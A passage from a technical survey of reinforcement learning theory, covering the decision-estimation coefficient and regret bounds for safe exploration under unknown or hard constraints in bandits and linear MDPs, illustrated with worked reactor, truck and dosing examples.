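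We can now add a button that earns no reward but displays the right code, like the revealing arms in Foster and Rakhlin's "cheating code" example. An agent that presses it with probability 1/(2γ) imposes a penalty of at least γ × 2 × 1/(2γ) = 1 on any opponent who picks a working code. This penalty cancels the largest possible regret, so the value for this reference model falls to 0.

### Estimation-to-Decisions

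Foster and colleagues turn the game into an algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D). In each round, an estimation procedure produces a model from all the results so far. E2D takes this model as the reference, computes the distribution p that achieves the minimum in the game, draws a decision from p, and passes the result back to the estimation procedure.

The regret bound follows almost directly from the definition. Subtract γ·D² from the regret on each round and add it back, where D² now compares the true model with the current estimate. Because the true model is in the class, the regret minus γ·D² is at most what the opponent could achieve, which is the DEC. Adding up T rounds gives

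regret ≤ T·dec_γ + γ·Est,

where dec_γ is the largest value over the estimates used and Est is the total squared Hellinger distance between the estimates and the truth, on the decisions the agent makes. For a finite class, a method due to Vovk keeps the expected value of Est below the logarithm of the number of models, which is 13.8 for a million models. If the true model is not in the class, the opponent's options do not include it, and the argument fails at its first step.

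For a bandit with A arms, Foster and colleagues prove that dec_γ is at most A/γ. The distribution they use is called inverse gap weighting. If an arm's estimated reward is g below that of the best-looking arm, the agent pulls it with probability

1 / (λ + 2γ·g),

with λ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. With two arms and estimates of 0.7 and 0.5, the agent pulls the worse-looking arm 19 percent of the time if γ is 10 and 2.4 percent of the time if γ is 100. Exploring each worse-looking arm costs at most g/(2γ·g) = 1/(2γ) per round in estimated reward. If one of these arms is really the best, the agent still pulls it often enough for the information to make up for the mistake.

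The regret is then at most A·T/γ + γ·Est. As γ rises, the first term falls and the second grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at γ = √(A·T/Est), which gives a bound of 2·√(A·T·Est).

In a bandit, Est can measure squared errors in the average rewards instead of Hellinger distance, and a standard estimation method keeps its expected value below A·log T. With 10 arms and a million rounds, this limit is about 138. The bound on expected regret is lowest when γ is about 269, where it is about 74,000, or 0.074 per round. A γ ten times too large or too small would raise the bound to about 375,000.

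Foster and colleagues also prove a bound in which log A replaces Est. This lowers the figure to about 9,600, because the agent only has to identify the best arm, not learn the exact average of each. Their proof shows that a suitable algorithm exists without constructing it, but later work supplied one.

Xie and colleagues note that low coverability implies a low DEC. But E2D needs a class of complete models, so its bound contains the logarithm of the number of models, whereas GOLF's bound contains the logarithm of the number of value functions. For the robot, a complete model would have to predict the next camera image.

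### Why the DEC is also necessary

Unlike the eluder dimension, the DEC also gives a lower bound on regret. Foster and colleagues show that for every algorithm there is a model in the class on which its regret is at least of order

max over γ of min(T·dec_γ, γ),

leaving out logarithms. The maximum covers values of γ of order √T or more, and the DEC here allows the opponent only models close to the reference.

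The proof starts by running the algorithm in an environment that follows the reference model M̄. The average frequency of each decision gives a distribution p. By the definition of the DEC, the opponent can choose a model M under which decisions drawn from p earn too little reward and reveal too little to distinguish M from M̄ reliably. The algorithm therefore makes similar decisions when M is true, and incurs the regret.

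For the bandit, suppose every arm gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 under M̄, and the opponent raises one arm's probability to 1/2 + Δ. Only pulls of that arm reveal the change, and each contributes at most 3Δ² to the Hellinger term. If the opponent picks the arm at random, the DEC is at least Δ/2 − 3γΔ²/A. Setting Δ = A/(12γ) gives a lower bound of A/(48γ), which matches the upper bound of A/γ up to a constant factor. Regret of order √(A·T) is therefore unavoidable, which is about 3,200 for 10 arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants.

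The same method shows that realizability achieves little by itself. For MDPs whose optimal value function is linear in d known features, Foster and colleagues derive a lower bound that grows as 2^d, or about a million for 20 features. If the environment is deterministic, the bound is only of order d.

These results imply that an algorithm can guarantee regret of order T^p for some p below 1 only if dec_γ shrinks at least as fast as some power of 1/γ. This condition is also sufficient when estimation is not too hard. It concerns the worst model in the class, so a particular environment may be easy even if the condition fails. Failure also does not rule out regret such as T/log T, which is sublinear but grows faster than T^p for every p below 1.

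### The constrained DEC and the estimation gap

Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, bring the upper and lower bounds closer together with a variant called the constrained DEC. In place of a penalty for information, it sets a limit:

dec^c_ε(M̄) = min over p of max over M of E[f^M(π_M) − f^M(π)], where M must satisfy E[D²(M(π), M̄(π))] ≤ ε².

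This constraint restricts the opponent to models that the agent could barely distinguish from the reference through its decisions. It is not a safety constraint, because the agent can still make any decision, however harmful.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret lies between T times the constrained DEC at ε = √(1/T) and T times its value at ε = √(Est/T). If the constrained DEC is proportional to ε, these bounds differ by a factor of √Est. For a class of a million models, this factor is at most about 3.7. For a class described by a million adjustable parameters, Est can be about a million, which makes the factor about 1,000.

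The 2023 paper left this gap open, and simple examples show why one formula is unlikely to close it. For ordinary bandits, the lower bound of √(A·T) is correct. For linear bandits with d features, the lower bound is √(d·T), but the best possible regret is of order d·√T, which matches the upper bound. With 100 features, the lower bound is ten times too small. Foster and colleagues (2021) conclude that a full answer needs measures besides the DEC.

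The 2023 paper also defines a version for agents judged only on their final decision. The agent chooses one distribution for exploring and another for the final decision. The measure includes regret only under the second, so it leaves out any harm the agent does while learning.

### Models that leave part of the environment open

E2D needs its model class to contain the true model, which is hard to arrange outside games and simulators. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) weakens this requirement by letting a model assign a set of distributions to each decision. On each round, the environment can choose any distribution from the set, and it can react to what the agent did earlier. In one example, a household robot predicts fairly well how objects move but can only narrow down how people will behave.

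*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains how to make decisions with such sets, called credal sets. The agent values each bet by its lowest expected payoff. If the probability of drawing a red ball is between 0.4 and 0.7, a bet that pays 100 if the ball is red is worth 40, and a bet that pays 100 if the ball is not red is worth 30. Regret in this framework compares the agent's reward with the best it could guarantee if it knew the correct set but not which probabilities the environment would choose from it.

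Appel and Kosoy adapt the DEC by redefining closeness between models, so that a model counts as close to the reference if its sets almost contain the reference's predictions. They prove an upper bound on regret using a version of E2D, and a weaker lower bound. If their coefficient shrinks like √ε, for instance, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound is of order T^(1/2), leaving aside the contribution from estimation. The bounds are still close enough to determine whether regret of order T^p is possible for some p below 1, provided that estimation is feasible.

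Their algorithms are not computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of about √T for a linear special case, and shows that several small generalizations of that case are NP-hard. In both papers, the sets restrict what the environment can do, but the agent can still take any action while it learns which set is correct.

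### When the agent may use only certified decisions

Under a hard constraint, an agent may use only decisions it has already certified as safe. This restriction cannot increase the eluder dimension, because removing actions cannot lengthen the longest sequence of surprises. It cannot increase coverability either, because removing policies cannot raise any of the highest probabilities in the sum. If only 2 of the 5 actions are certified at each point in the tree, coverability falls from almost ten million to 2^10 = 1,024.

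The regret bounds can still fail because they rely on optimism. If the policy with the highest imagined reward is not certified, the agent has to choose another, whose imagined reward may be lower than the best real reward. Suppose the agent at the two doors is only allowed to stay outside. Its coverability is 1 and it predicts its reward of 0.3 perfectly, but its regret grows by 0.7 per step forever.

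Completeness also becomes harder to satisfy, because the next-step values must come from the best certified action, which can change whenever the agent certifies a new one.

The DEC can rise because the agent has fewer distributions to choose from while the opponent has the same models. The two possible worlds look the same from outside the doors, so the information term is zero, the DEC is 0.7 for every γ, and regret is linear. If the agent could open either door and return to the start after each episode, the DEC would be 0 for any γ of at least 1/2.

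One response is to compare the agent only with the best policy it is allowed to use. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) does this. Its algorithm keeps the agent within states that confidence bounds certify as safe and finishes exploring after a bounded number of steps. The resulting policy is nearly as good as the best policy restricted to the safe space. By this standard, restricting the agent can make its problem easier. If 10 of a bandit's 100 arms are certified as safe, the bound on the DEC falls from 100/γ to 10/γ.

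A bound proved for an agent with access to all decisions may not hold for one limited to safe decisions, even when the best decision is safe. This happens in the example of the padlock with the button if every code is certified but the button is not, because it might set off an alarm. The best decision is to enter the right code, which is certified, so the fairer comparison uses the same policy as before. But without the button, the DEC for the reference model in which no code works rises from 0 back to almost 1 for moderate γ. The agent must again try codes one by one, when a single press would have revealed the right one.

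Some recent work combines complexity measures with constraints. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses the eluder dimension to prove guarantees about the agent's final policy. Such a guarantee does not by itself limit constraint violations by earlier policies.

A safe agent also explores to find out which other decisions are safe. Trying a drug dose already certified as safe may bring little benefit and reveal little about which dose is best, but it may show that the next dose up is safe. The DEC treats the set of available decisions as fixed, so it assigns no value to enlarging that set. Researchers have developed a similar per-round measure for learning an unknown safety constraint.

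## Learning an unknown safety constraint from a small set of safe actions

An agent may know what it must avoid without knowing which actions cause it. For example, the operators of a chemical reactor know how much pressure the vessel can bear, but perhaps not how much each adjustment raises the pressure. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies how an agent can learn such a constraint without breaking it. The paper's central quantity resembles the DEC but counts information about the constraint, and the agent may choose only among actions it has certified as safe.

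### The learning problem

Suppose an agent adjusts a reactor's temperature and flow once an hour. It first sees a context, such as the weather, and then picks an action, which is a pair of changes from the standard settings. Afterwards it learns that hour's prices and can calculate the loss, between 0 and 1, of every action it could have taken. Theorists call this full information. The only safety information it gets is a noisy pressure reading for the action it took.

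An unknown function f* gives the amount by which an action exceeds the limit in a given context, so action a is safe in context x if f*(a, x) ≤ 0. The agent knows a function class F that contains f*. An adversary may choose the contexts and prices, but f* never changes. Regret is the agent's total loss minus that of the best single action that is safe in every round. This benchmark is modest because if large changes are unsafe on one hot afternoon, they are excluded on cold nights too.

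The agent also starts with a safe set A₀, whose actions are safe in every context. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025), which lets the constraint change slowly over time, also assumes a known safe starting point, because without one even the first action might be unsafe.

### How the algorithm picks a safe action

The algorithm relies on two existing learning procedures, which Sridharan and Yoo call oracles. A regression oracle predicts the constraint value of each action the agent takes. With high probability, its squared prediction errors sum to at most R over the whole run, where R is of order log |F| for a finite class F and d·log T for a linear class with d features. A learning oracle recommends low-loss actions from a set the agent provides each round, without accounting for safety. It does nearly as well as the best action that appears in all of these sets.

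On each round, the agent keeps the functions in F that rate all of A₀ as safe and whose squared differences from the past predictions add up to at most R. Call the surviving functions F_t. The agent then forms two sets:

O_t = actions that are safe under at least one function in F_t

P_t = actions that are safe under every function in F_t

As long as f* has not been ruled out, the optimistic set O_t contains every safe action, and the pessimistic set P_t contains only safe ones. The learning oracle recommends a probability distribution over O_t. Because some actions in O_t may be unsafe, a map M converts the recommendation into a distribution over P_t, from which the agent draws its action. If the oracle recommends raising the temperature by 8 degrees and the agent has certified changes of up to 5, M might return 5. Finally, the agent passes the prices to the learning oracle and the pressure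 reading to the regression oracle.

### The price of information

Replacing a recommended action with a safe one usually costs something, but the safe action may also teach the agent about the constraint. The width of an action is the largest disagreement about it among the functions in F_t. If the width is large, a reading for that action can rule out some of these functions. For any price κ above zero, Sridharan and Yoo define

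V_κ = (extra loss of the safe action over the recommended one) − κ × (width of the safe action).

Both terms are averages over the random draws, and the extra loss assumes the worst possible prices. V_κ is the part of the extra loss that the information does not pay for. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the algorithm never breaks the constraint, and for every κ

regret ≤ Σ V_κ + κ·W + L + √(2T·log(1/δ)),

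where the sum runs over the T rounds and

W = min over α of [ αT + 20·R·E(α)/α ].

L is the learning oracle's own regret and E(α) is the eluder dimension of the constraint class at scale α.

The best safe action is in O_t on every round, so the recommended actions lose at most L more than it does. By definition, playing the safe actions instead adds at most V_κ plus κ times the width to the loss on each round. The widths add up to at most W, because rounds with a width below α contribute at most αT in total, and the eluder dimension limits how many rounds can have a larger width. The last term accounts for unlucky outcomes in the agent's random draws.

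The bound is simplest when the map keeps the ratio of extra loss to width below a fixed level. Let κ* be the largest value this ratio can take. Setting κ = κ* makes every V_κ zero or negative, so only κ*·W and the last two terms remain. Suppose that R is 28, the eluder dimension is 10 and there are a million rounds. W is then about 150,000, so κ*·W averages 0.15 per round if κ* is 1. If κ* is 10, it averages 1.5, which guarantees nothing because no loss exceeds 1. Reducing that average to 0.15 takes a hundred million rounds with the same R and eluder dimension.

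The agent does not need to know the right value of the trade-off parameter in advance. Sridharan and Yoo suggest treating the values 1, 2, 4, …, √T as the arms of a bandit. Every arm plays only actions from P_t, so a poorly chosen value reduces reward without compromising safety. For general classes, however, the theorem shows only that a suitable algorithm exists. The proof that a learning oracle exists does not construct one, and finding the best map requires solving a minimax problem every round.

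### Why a small eluder dimension is not enough

If violations only have to be small on average, the agent needs no map and can follow the recommendations from O_t directly. The recommended action is safe under at least one function in F_t, and f* is also in F_t, so the action exceeds the limit by at most the action's width. The total violation is therefore at most W, and the regret at most L. Sridharan and Yoo state this result on the lax reading, in which safe rounds can offset unsafe ones, but their argument bounds the violation on each round separately, so the result also holds on the strict reading.

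Under a hard constraint, a small eluder dimension is no longer enough. Suppose the reactor runs at its pressure limit, so the pressure must not rise. The pressure changes by a weighted sum of the two adjustments, with unknown weights. At least half of all adjustments are safe whatever the weights are. But every adjustment except zero raises the pressure under some choice of weights, so the agent can certify only the zero adjustment as safe. The reading for that adjustment is zero plus noise whatever the weights are, so the agent learns nothing from it and P_t never grows.

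The eluder dimension of this class is only of order d·log(1/ε), and both oracles are easy to build. Yet if the best safe adjustment would save 0.5 per round, the agent's regret after a million rounds is 500,000. V_κ reflects this problem because changing nothing has a width of zero, which keeps V_κ at 0.5 or more however large κ is.

### Safe sets that cannot expand

The lower bound generalizes this example. Let P* be a set of safe actions, each of which loses at least c more per round than the best safe action. Suppose also that for every action outside P*, some function in F agrees with f* on all of P* but classifies that action as unsafe. Then even an agent that knew the constraint perfectly on P* could not certify any action outside it. An agent that starts with P* and takes only certified actions therefore never leaves P*, and its regret after T rounds is at least c·T. In the two-door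 Heaven or Hell example, P* contains only the action of staying outside, and c is 0.7.

Sridharan and Yoo prove that such a set exists whenever, for some κ, the long-run average of V_κ stays at or above some c > 0 for every possible map. Their proof uses a map that selects a certified action within c of the best safe action if there is one, and otherwise selects the certified action with the largest width. The assumption about V_κ rules out the first case, so the agent explores forever. Because the eluder dimension is finite at every scale, the widths of all certified actions shrink to zero. P* is the set of all actions the agent ever certifies. The agent knows the constraint perfectly on P* but still can't certify any action outside it.

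The theorem assumes no contexts, losses that stay the same on every round, and unsafe actions that each have the same loss as the best safe one. Fixing the losses does not weaken the conclusion much, since an adversary who may choose any losses can also choose constant ones. The reliance on a long-run limit is a more serious restriction. The theorem shows when sublinear regret is impossible, but not that regret over a million rounds must grow in proportion to κ*, so an agent might do much better than the upper bound suggests.

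The proof also assumes that a safe agent never takes an uncertified action, but an agent that is allowed a small probability of failure might take one. Suppose an agent can stay idle or open one of 1,000 boxes, at most one of which is dangerous. It can't certify any box, so its safe set can't expand. But a box picked at random has at least a 99.9 percent chance of being harmless, and the agent can keep opening that same box forever. If the permitted failure probability is 1 percent, this agent satisfies the hard constraint and has almost no regret. The lower bound is therefore best read as a result about agents that certify every action.

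For problems with finitely many actions, Sridharan and Yoo bound κ* by assuming that any two candidate constraints differ by at least Δ₀ on some action in A₀. Then κ* is at most 1/Δ₀, or 5 if Δ₀ is 0.2. This assumption is strong because it lets the agent identify the constraint without leaving the initial safe set.

### A linear constraint in two dimensions

Linear constraints need a weaker assumption, because what the agent learns from small actions carries over to larger ones. Suppose now that the reactor's pressure may rise by up to b = 0.1. Adjustments are vectors of length at most 1, and the initial safe set is the disc of adjustments of length at most 0.1. The agent can infer that the vector of unknown weights has length at most 1, because a longer vector would make some adjustment in the disc unsafe. The noise in each pressure reading has a standard deviation of 0.1.

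To learn the weight for temperature, the agent can repeatedly make a temperature change of 0.1, which moves the pressure by only 0.1 times the weight. To estimate the weight to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, it needs

(1.96 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1))² ≈ 385 plays,

and 770 for both weights. If it could safely make changes of length 1, four plays per weight would be enough. The number of plays grows as 1/b², so with a disc of radius 0.01 each weight would take about 38,400.

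Suppose the agent now knows that the weight for temperature is between 0.4 and 0.6. A temperature change of 0.25 is safe if the weight is 0.4, but the limit is 0.167 if the weight is 0.6. When the learning oracle recommends 0.25, the map shrinks the change to 0.167, the largest the agent can certify as safe. If losses change by at most 1 per unit of adjustment, this adds at most 0.083 to the loss. The width of the smaller change is 0.2 × 0.167 = 0.033, so the added loss is at most 2.5 times the width. The agent also learns faster than before, because one reading at 0.167 is as informative as about 2.8 readings at 0.1.

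Sridharan and Yoo prove that this shrinking map works for linear constraints in general. If the surviving functions disagree by w about the recommended action, the agent can keep at least a fraction b/(b + w) of that action. In the example, w is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the fraction is two thirds. κ* is then at most D_ℓ·D_a/b, where D_ℓ is the fastest rate at which losses change and D_a is the length of the longest action. For the reactor, this bound is 10.

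The resulting regret is of order (d/b)·√T, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 2 and b = 0.1, that is 20,000 over a million rounds, or 0.02 per round. With b = 0.01, it is 200,000. These calculations omit the constants, which are large, as the earlier figure of 1.5 per round shows. The bound grows without limit as b approaches zero, and b = 0 is the case of the earlier reactor example, where the pressure has no room to rise.

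Regret of order √T still improves on the regret of the best earlier algorithm for this setting, which Chaudhary and Kalathil published in 2022. That algorithm finishes exploring before it starts to exploit, and its regret is of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. The shrinking map avoids a separate exploration phase because the agent uses the same actions to pursue low losses and gather information. Sridharan and Yoo also extend the method to m linear constraints, which multiplies the regret bound by m.

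Shrinking works here because if an adjustment is safe, so is every smaller one in the same direction. Other safe sets can have more awkward shapes, such as those created by limits on power flow in an electricity grid. *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set* (2023) introduces a property called sharpness, which is related to how hard it is to learn within a given safe set, and uses it to identify a class of sets with sublinear regret bounds. This class includes all convex sets.

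### When the agent sees only its own rewards

Sridharan and Yoo leave open the case of bandit feedback, where the agent learns the loss of only the action it took. Most guarantees for this case assume that rewards come from a fixed unknown function plus noise, not from an adversary. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives algorithms with regret bounds for linear rewards and costs, and extends the approach to nonlinear functions with a bound that again depends on the eluder dimension.

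Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, show how much a hard constraint adds to the regret in the linear case. Their algorithm adds random noise to its estimates of the rewards and constraints, finds the best action for these perturbed estimates, and then moves that action towards a known safe one until it can certify the result. With high probability it never breaks a constraint, and its regret is of order

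(1 + gap/margin) × √(d³·T),

where the gap is how much less reward the safe action earns than the best one, and the margin is how far it stays below the limit. With a gap of 0.5, the first factor is 6 for a margin of 0.1 and 51 for a margin of 0.01. If violations only have to grow more slowly than T, another version of the algorithm keeps both regret and total violation to order √(d³·T). It needs no known safe action, and the margin does not appear in its bounds.

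In some problems, the agent can work out an initial safe set. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) considers a doctor who chooses a dose for each patient. The safety constraint limits a quantity equal to a known, increasing function of the dose, multiplied by the sum of the patient's unknown sensitivity and random noise. A dose of zero is always safe, and known bounds on the sensitivity and noise imply that small doses are too. If the limit is 0.5, the sensitivity is at most 1 and the noise parameter is 0.1, then any dose for which the function is at most 38 percent of its maximum stays within the limit with 99 percent probability.

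The regret bound is of order d√T in the linear case and depends on the eluder dimension for general classes. Both bounds contain a factor that grows as the limit approaches zero. However, learning from small doses is unusually easy in this model because the noise shrinks with the dose. Dividing the observed cost by the dose's effect therefore estimates the patient's sensitivity equally accurately at any dose above zero. In the reactor, where the noise stays the same, a tenfold smaller action requires a hundred times as many readings for the same accuracy.

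Dragazis and Pacchiano also limit the cost that actually occurs, whereas Pacchiano and colleagues constrain the expected cost. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, a baseline that controlled only the expected cost exceeded the limit on 13 to 24 percent of rounds, depending on the limit. Dragazis and Pacchiano's algorithm exceeded it on 0.02 percent.

### Bounds without an eluder term

*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2026) proves a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, that does not depend on the eluder dimension. The agent gets bandit feedback and knows one safe action and its cost. The constraint limits only the expected cost of the agent's randomized choice in each context.

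The theorem mainly requires that any mixture of two candidate cost functions is also a candidate, and that a fairly small number of functions can approximate the whole class. The logarithm of this number is the class's covering entropy. Hu and colleagues prove that these conditions also keep the eluder dimension small, so their theorem does not apply to cost classes with a large eluder dimension. They construct a family of problems in which their bound is of order T^(1/2) and the earlier bound of Pacchiano and colleagues is of order T^(5/8), ignoring logarithms. This improvement comes from the reward part of the bound. The cost part improves only by a logarithmic factor, and this gain disappears if the earlier analysis uses a coarser scale for the eluder dimension.

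Hu and colleagues also show that small covering entropy alone is not enough. In a medical version of their example, a new treatment is better than the old one for each of a million types of patient, but it may harm one unknown type. The agent must not give the new treatment to the harmed type with probability above 1/2. The covering entropy is about 14, and a regression oracle can fit all past data perfectly. But testing the treatment on one type gives almost no information about the others, so the agent must be cautious with each type until it has tested the treatment on that type. If the treatment harms nobody, then with probability at least 96 percent, an agent that must be safe with 99 percent probability has a regret of at least 125,000 after a million patients.

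This proof covers agents that take actions they don't know to be safe. An agent can probably open one random box without causing harm, but here it would have to take that risk with most of a million types, and these would almost certainly include the harmed type if there were one. The eluder dimension of this cost class is a million, which correctly indicates how hard the problem is. Adding all mixtures to the class, as the theorem requires, raises the covering entropy from 14 to the order of a million.

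### Problems with states

In a bandit, the agent can certify each action separately, but in a problem with states it must also stay out of unsafe states. Sridharan and Yoo also leave this setting to future work, and the results that cover it assume much more about the environment.

*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) studies a system whose state is a single number, such as the temperature of a tank. The next state is an unknown multiple of the current state, plus an unknown multiple of the agent's action, plus noise. The paper's algorithm keeps the state within a safe region with high probability and has regret of order √T over T steps, up to logarithmic factors. Regret is measured against the best controller whose action is proportional to the state, truncated to respect the safety limits.

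Schiffer and Janson find that the agent learns faster with safety limits than without them when the limits affect the best controller. A proportional controller's action is always a fixed multiple of the state, so its data can't separate the action's effect from the state's. Truncating the action to stay within the safety limits changes this ratio, which makes the two effects distinguishable.

With many states, the agent needs another way to transfer what it learns between states. Kitamura and colleagues extend the method for linear constrained bandits to MDPs with linear structure, where the agent starts with a baseline policy that satisfies the safety constraint with some slack.

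## Linear Markov decision processes with constraints during learning

A linear MDP makes it possible to transfer knowledge between states by describing every state-action pair with the same d numbers, its features φ(s, a). The reward, the cost and the probability of each next state are all weighted sums of these features:

r(s, a) = ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩

c(s, a) = ⟨γ, φ(s, a)⟩

P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨μ(s′), φ(s, a)⟩

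The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The agent knows φ but must learn the weights θ, γ and μ, which may differ between steps of an episode.

Suppose an agent drives a truck down a mountain road and chooses its speed at each bend. Every speed behaves like a mix of a slow mode and a fast mode, and its features are the shares of the two modes. If the truck skids on 1 percent of bends in slow mode and 11 percent in fast mode, then at a speed with features (0.7, 0.3) it skids on 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 11 = 4 percent. A policy's expected total reward after each choice is also a weighted sum of the features. The agent therefore needs only two weights per step to evaluate every speed, and it can apply them to bends it has never seen.

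### Safe actions that lead to unsafe states

The truck can take an action that respects the limit now but leads to a state where every action violates it, just as the drone can fly too far to return on its remaining battery. For example, the truck could turn onto a side road that starts out flat but later becomes so steep that the brakes overheat at any speed.

Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, rule out such a road by assuming that the agent knows a safe action in every state. The agent can then treat the safety of each step separately, as in a bandit.

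Shi and colleagues do allow the environment to contain unsafe states. Their algorithm plans backwards from the last step of the episode. At each earlier step, it permits an action only if it can certify as safe every state that might follow, and it treats a state with no permitted action as unsafe. This is how the truck learns to avoid the turn, and why the algorithm needs a list of possible next states. The truck would end up on the steep road if the list omitted that road after a turn that leads to it. Wrongly listing the steep road after a harmless turn would keep the truck from ever taking that turn, even if the best route required it.

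Their regret bound is of order dH³√(dK)/Δ, where H is the number of steps per episode, K the number of episodes and Δ a safety margin. They also prove a lower bound of order max(dH√K, H/Δ²), so some dependence on the margin is unavoidable.

Shi and colleagues obtain these results for linear mixture MDPs, where the transition probabilities are an unknown mixture of known ones. They argue that in a linear MDP the agent can eventually reach any state from any other, so no algorithm could avoid the unsafe ones. This argument fits the truck, which risks a skid at every speed. It does not hold for all linear MDPs, because any finite MDP, even one with states that are easy to avoid, is linear if each state-action pair has its own feature. With such features, however, d equals the number of pairs, and nothing the agent learns about one pair carries over to another.

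### Certifying actions in every state

The algorithm of Amani and colleagues is a safe version of LSVI-UCB, an optimistic algorithm for linear MDPs from 2020. It must satisfy a hard constraint, c(s, a) ≤ τ, at every step, and it receives a noisy cost reading after each action. For the truck, let the cost be the brake temperature on a scale from 0 to 1, with a limit of 0.5. The known safe action is driving in pure slow mode, which has a known cost of 0.1.

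The agent first estimates which actions are safe. It splits each action's features into a part along the safe action's features, whose cost it knows, and a remainder, whose cost it has to estimate. It certifies an action if the known cost plus the highest plausible cost of the remainder is at most τ. Suppose the agent has found that pure fast mode costs between 0.4 and 1. A speed with 40 percent fast mode then costs at most 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46, so the agent certifies it. A speed with 50 percent fast mode could cost 0.55, so the agent can't certify it yet. Once the agent has narrowed the range to between 0.6 and 0.8, the second speed costs at most 0.45 and becomes available. The certified set is never empty because the safe action has no remainder.

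The agent then picks the certified action with the highest optimistic value. Ordinary optimism is not enough here, because the best safe action may not be certified yet. LSVI-UCB adds a bonus to each action's estimated value in proportion to the uncertainty about it. Amani and colleagues multiply this bonus by

κ = 2H/(τ − τ₀) + 1,

where τ₀ is the cost of the known safe action. With episodes of 10 steps and a gap of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, κ is 51.

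This number comes from the following calculation. Suppose the cost of the best speed is known to within 0.1. As in the linear bandit, the agent can certify a version of this speed shrunk towards the safe action, which keeps a fraction 0.4/(0.4 + 2 × 0.1) = 2/3 of it. At most 10 units of reward are available in an episode, so shrinking loses at most 10/3, or about 3.3. The extra bonus for the shrunk speed is (κ − 1) times its remaining uncertainty, which is 50 × 2/3 × 0.1, or about 3.3, enough to offset the loss. The imagined value of a certified action is therefore at least as high as the best real value, and the usual argument for optimism applies.

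With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the regret satisfies

R ≤ 2H√(T·log(dT/δ)) + (1 + κ)·β·√(2dHT·log(1 + K/(dλ))),

where T = KH is the total number of steps, β is a confidence width of order dH, λ is a small constant used in the estimation, and κ takes its largest value over all states and steps. Amani and colleagues summarize this as order κ√(d³H³T), with no violations, and describe κ as a constant that characterizes the safety constraints. However, κ grows in proportion to H and to the inverse of the gap, so it can be large. For the truck, leaving out constants and logarithms, κ√(d³H³T) falls below the trivial loss of 1 per step after 8,000 steps if κ is 1, but only after about 21 million if κ is 51.

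In simulations with 10,000 episodes, the algorithm never broke the constraint, whereas LSVI-UCB with a penalty on costs did. Larger penalties reduced both violations and reward. Amani and colleagues treated β as a tuning parameter in their implementations, so the theorem does not directly guarantee the safety they observed.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) study the case where every state has a safe action but the agent does not know which one, so even its first action may break the limit. Their algorithm explores aggressively early on and raises a penalty whenever it observes a violation. For linear costs, it keeps the total violation, on the strict reading, to order H√(dK). They also prove a lower bound of order √(HK), which is about 3,200 for a million episodes (K) of 10 steps (H), ignoring constants.

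### Star-convexity

An agent can shrink an action towards the safe one only if the shrunk action is also available. Amani and colleagues therefore assume that the available actions form a star-convex set around the safe action. This means that a straight line from the safe action's features to those of any other available action stays inside the set. A disc containing the safe action qualifies, and so does a set of narrow spokes that meet at the safe action, but two separate regions do not.

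If the truck had only two gears, slow and fast, its actions would be two separate points. The agent would learn nothing about the fast gear by driving in the slow one, so it might never be able to certify the fast gear, even if that gear was safe and earned far more reward.

Amani and colleagues also give a version of their algorithm that doesn't require star-convexity. It chooses actions at random and limits only the expected cost of each choice. If the fast gear costs 0.7, a truck that uses each gear half the time has an expected cost of 0.4, which is within the limit. But its brakes still reach 0.7 at half the bends, so this version does not satisfy the original hard constraint.

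*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that star-convexity often fails in traffic. A car joining a road can slow down and let another car pass, or accelerate and merge ahead of it. An intermediate speed would cause a collision, so the car's safe options form two separate regions.

They also report a flaw in Amani and colleagues' proof. An agent's value estimates depend on the same data it uses to check them, so standard error bounds don't apply directly. The usual remedy is to make a finite list of value functions that includes a close match for any function the agent might produce, and to control the errors for the whole list at once. The length of this list is called the covering number. In an unconstrained problem, the value of a state is the highest estimate over a fixed set of actions, so a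 small change in the estimates changes the value only slightly. The safe algorithm takes the highest estimate over certified actions only, so a small change in the data can add or remove an action and make the value jump. Amani and colleagues used the covering number for unconstrained problems, which does not account for these jumps.

Roknilamouki and colleagues use star-convexity to repair the proof. They compare two value functions in two steps, first changing the estimated rewards with the constraints fixed, then changing the constraints. In a star-convex set, if the new constraints exclude an action, they still allow a slightly smaller version of it. With a gap of 0.4 and a change of 0.01 in the constraint parameters, the action has to shrink by at most 2.4 percent. The corrected regret bound has an additional factor of order √log(1/gap), which hardly matters in practice. For a gap of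 0.01, two features, a million episodes and δ = 0.01, it increases the standard exploration bonus by about 11 percent.

### A cautious first phase

The repair does not work for sets with holes. In an example from Roknilamouki and colleagues, actions are numbers between 0 and 1 with the middle third missing, and larger actions earn more. Action a is safe in state s if γ·s·a is within the limit. As the estimate of γ falls, the best certified action jumps from 1/3 to 2/3. The jump happens at a different value of γ in each state, so the covering number is at least the number of states, and is infinite if there are infinitely many states.

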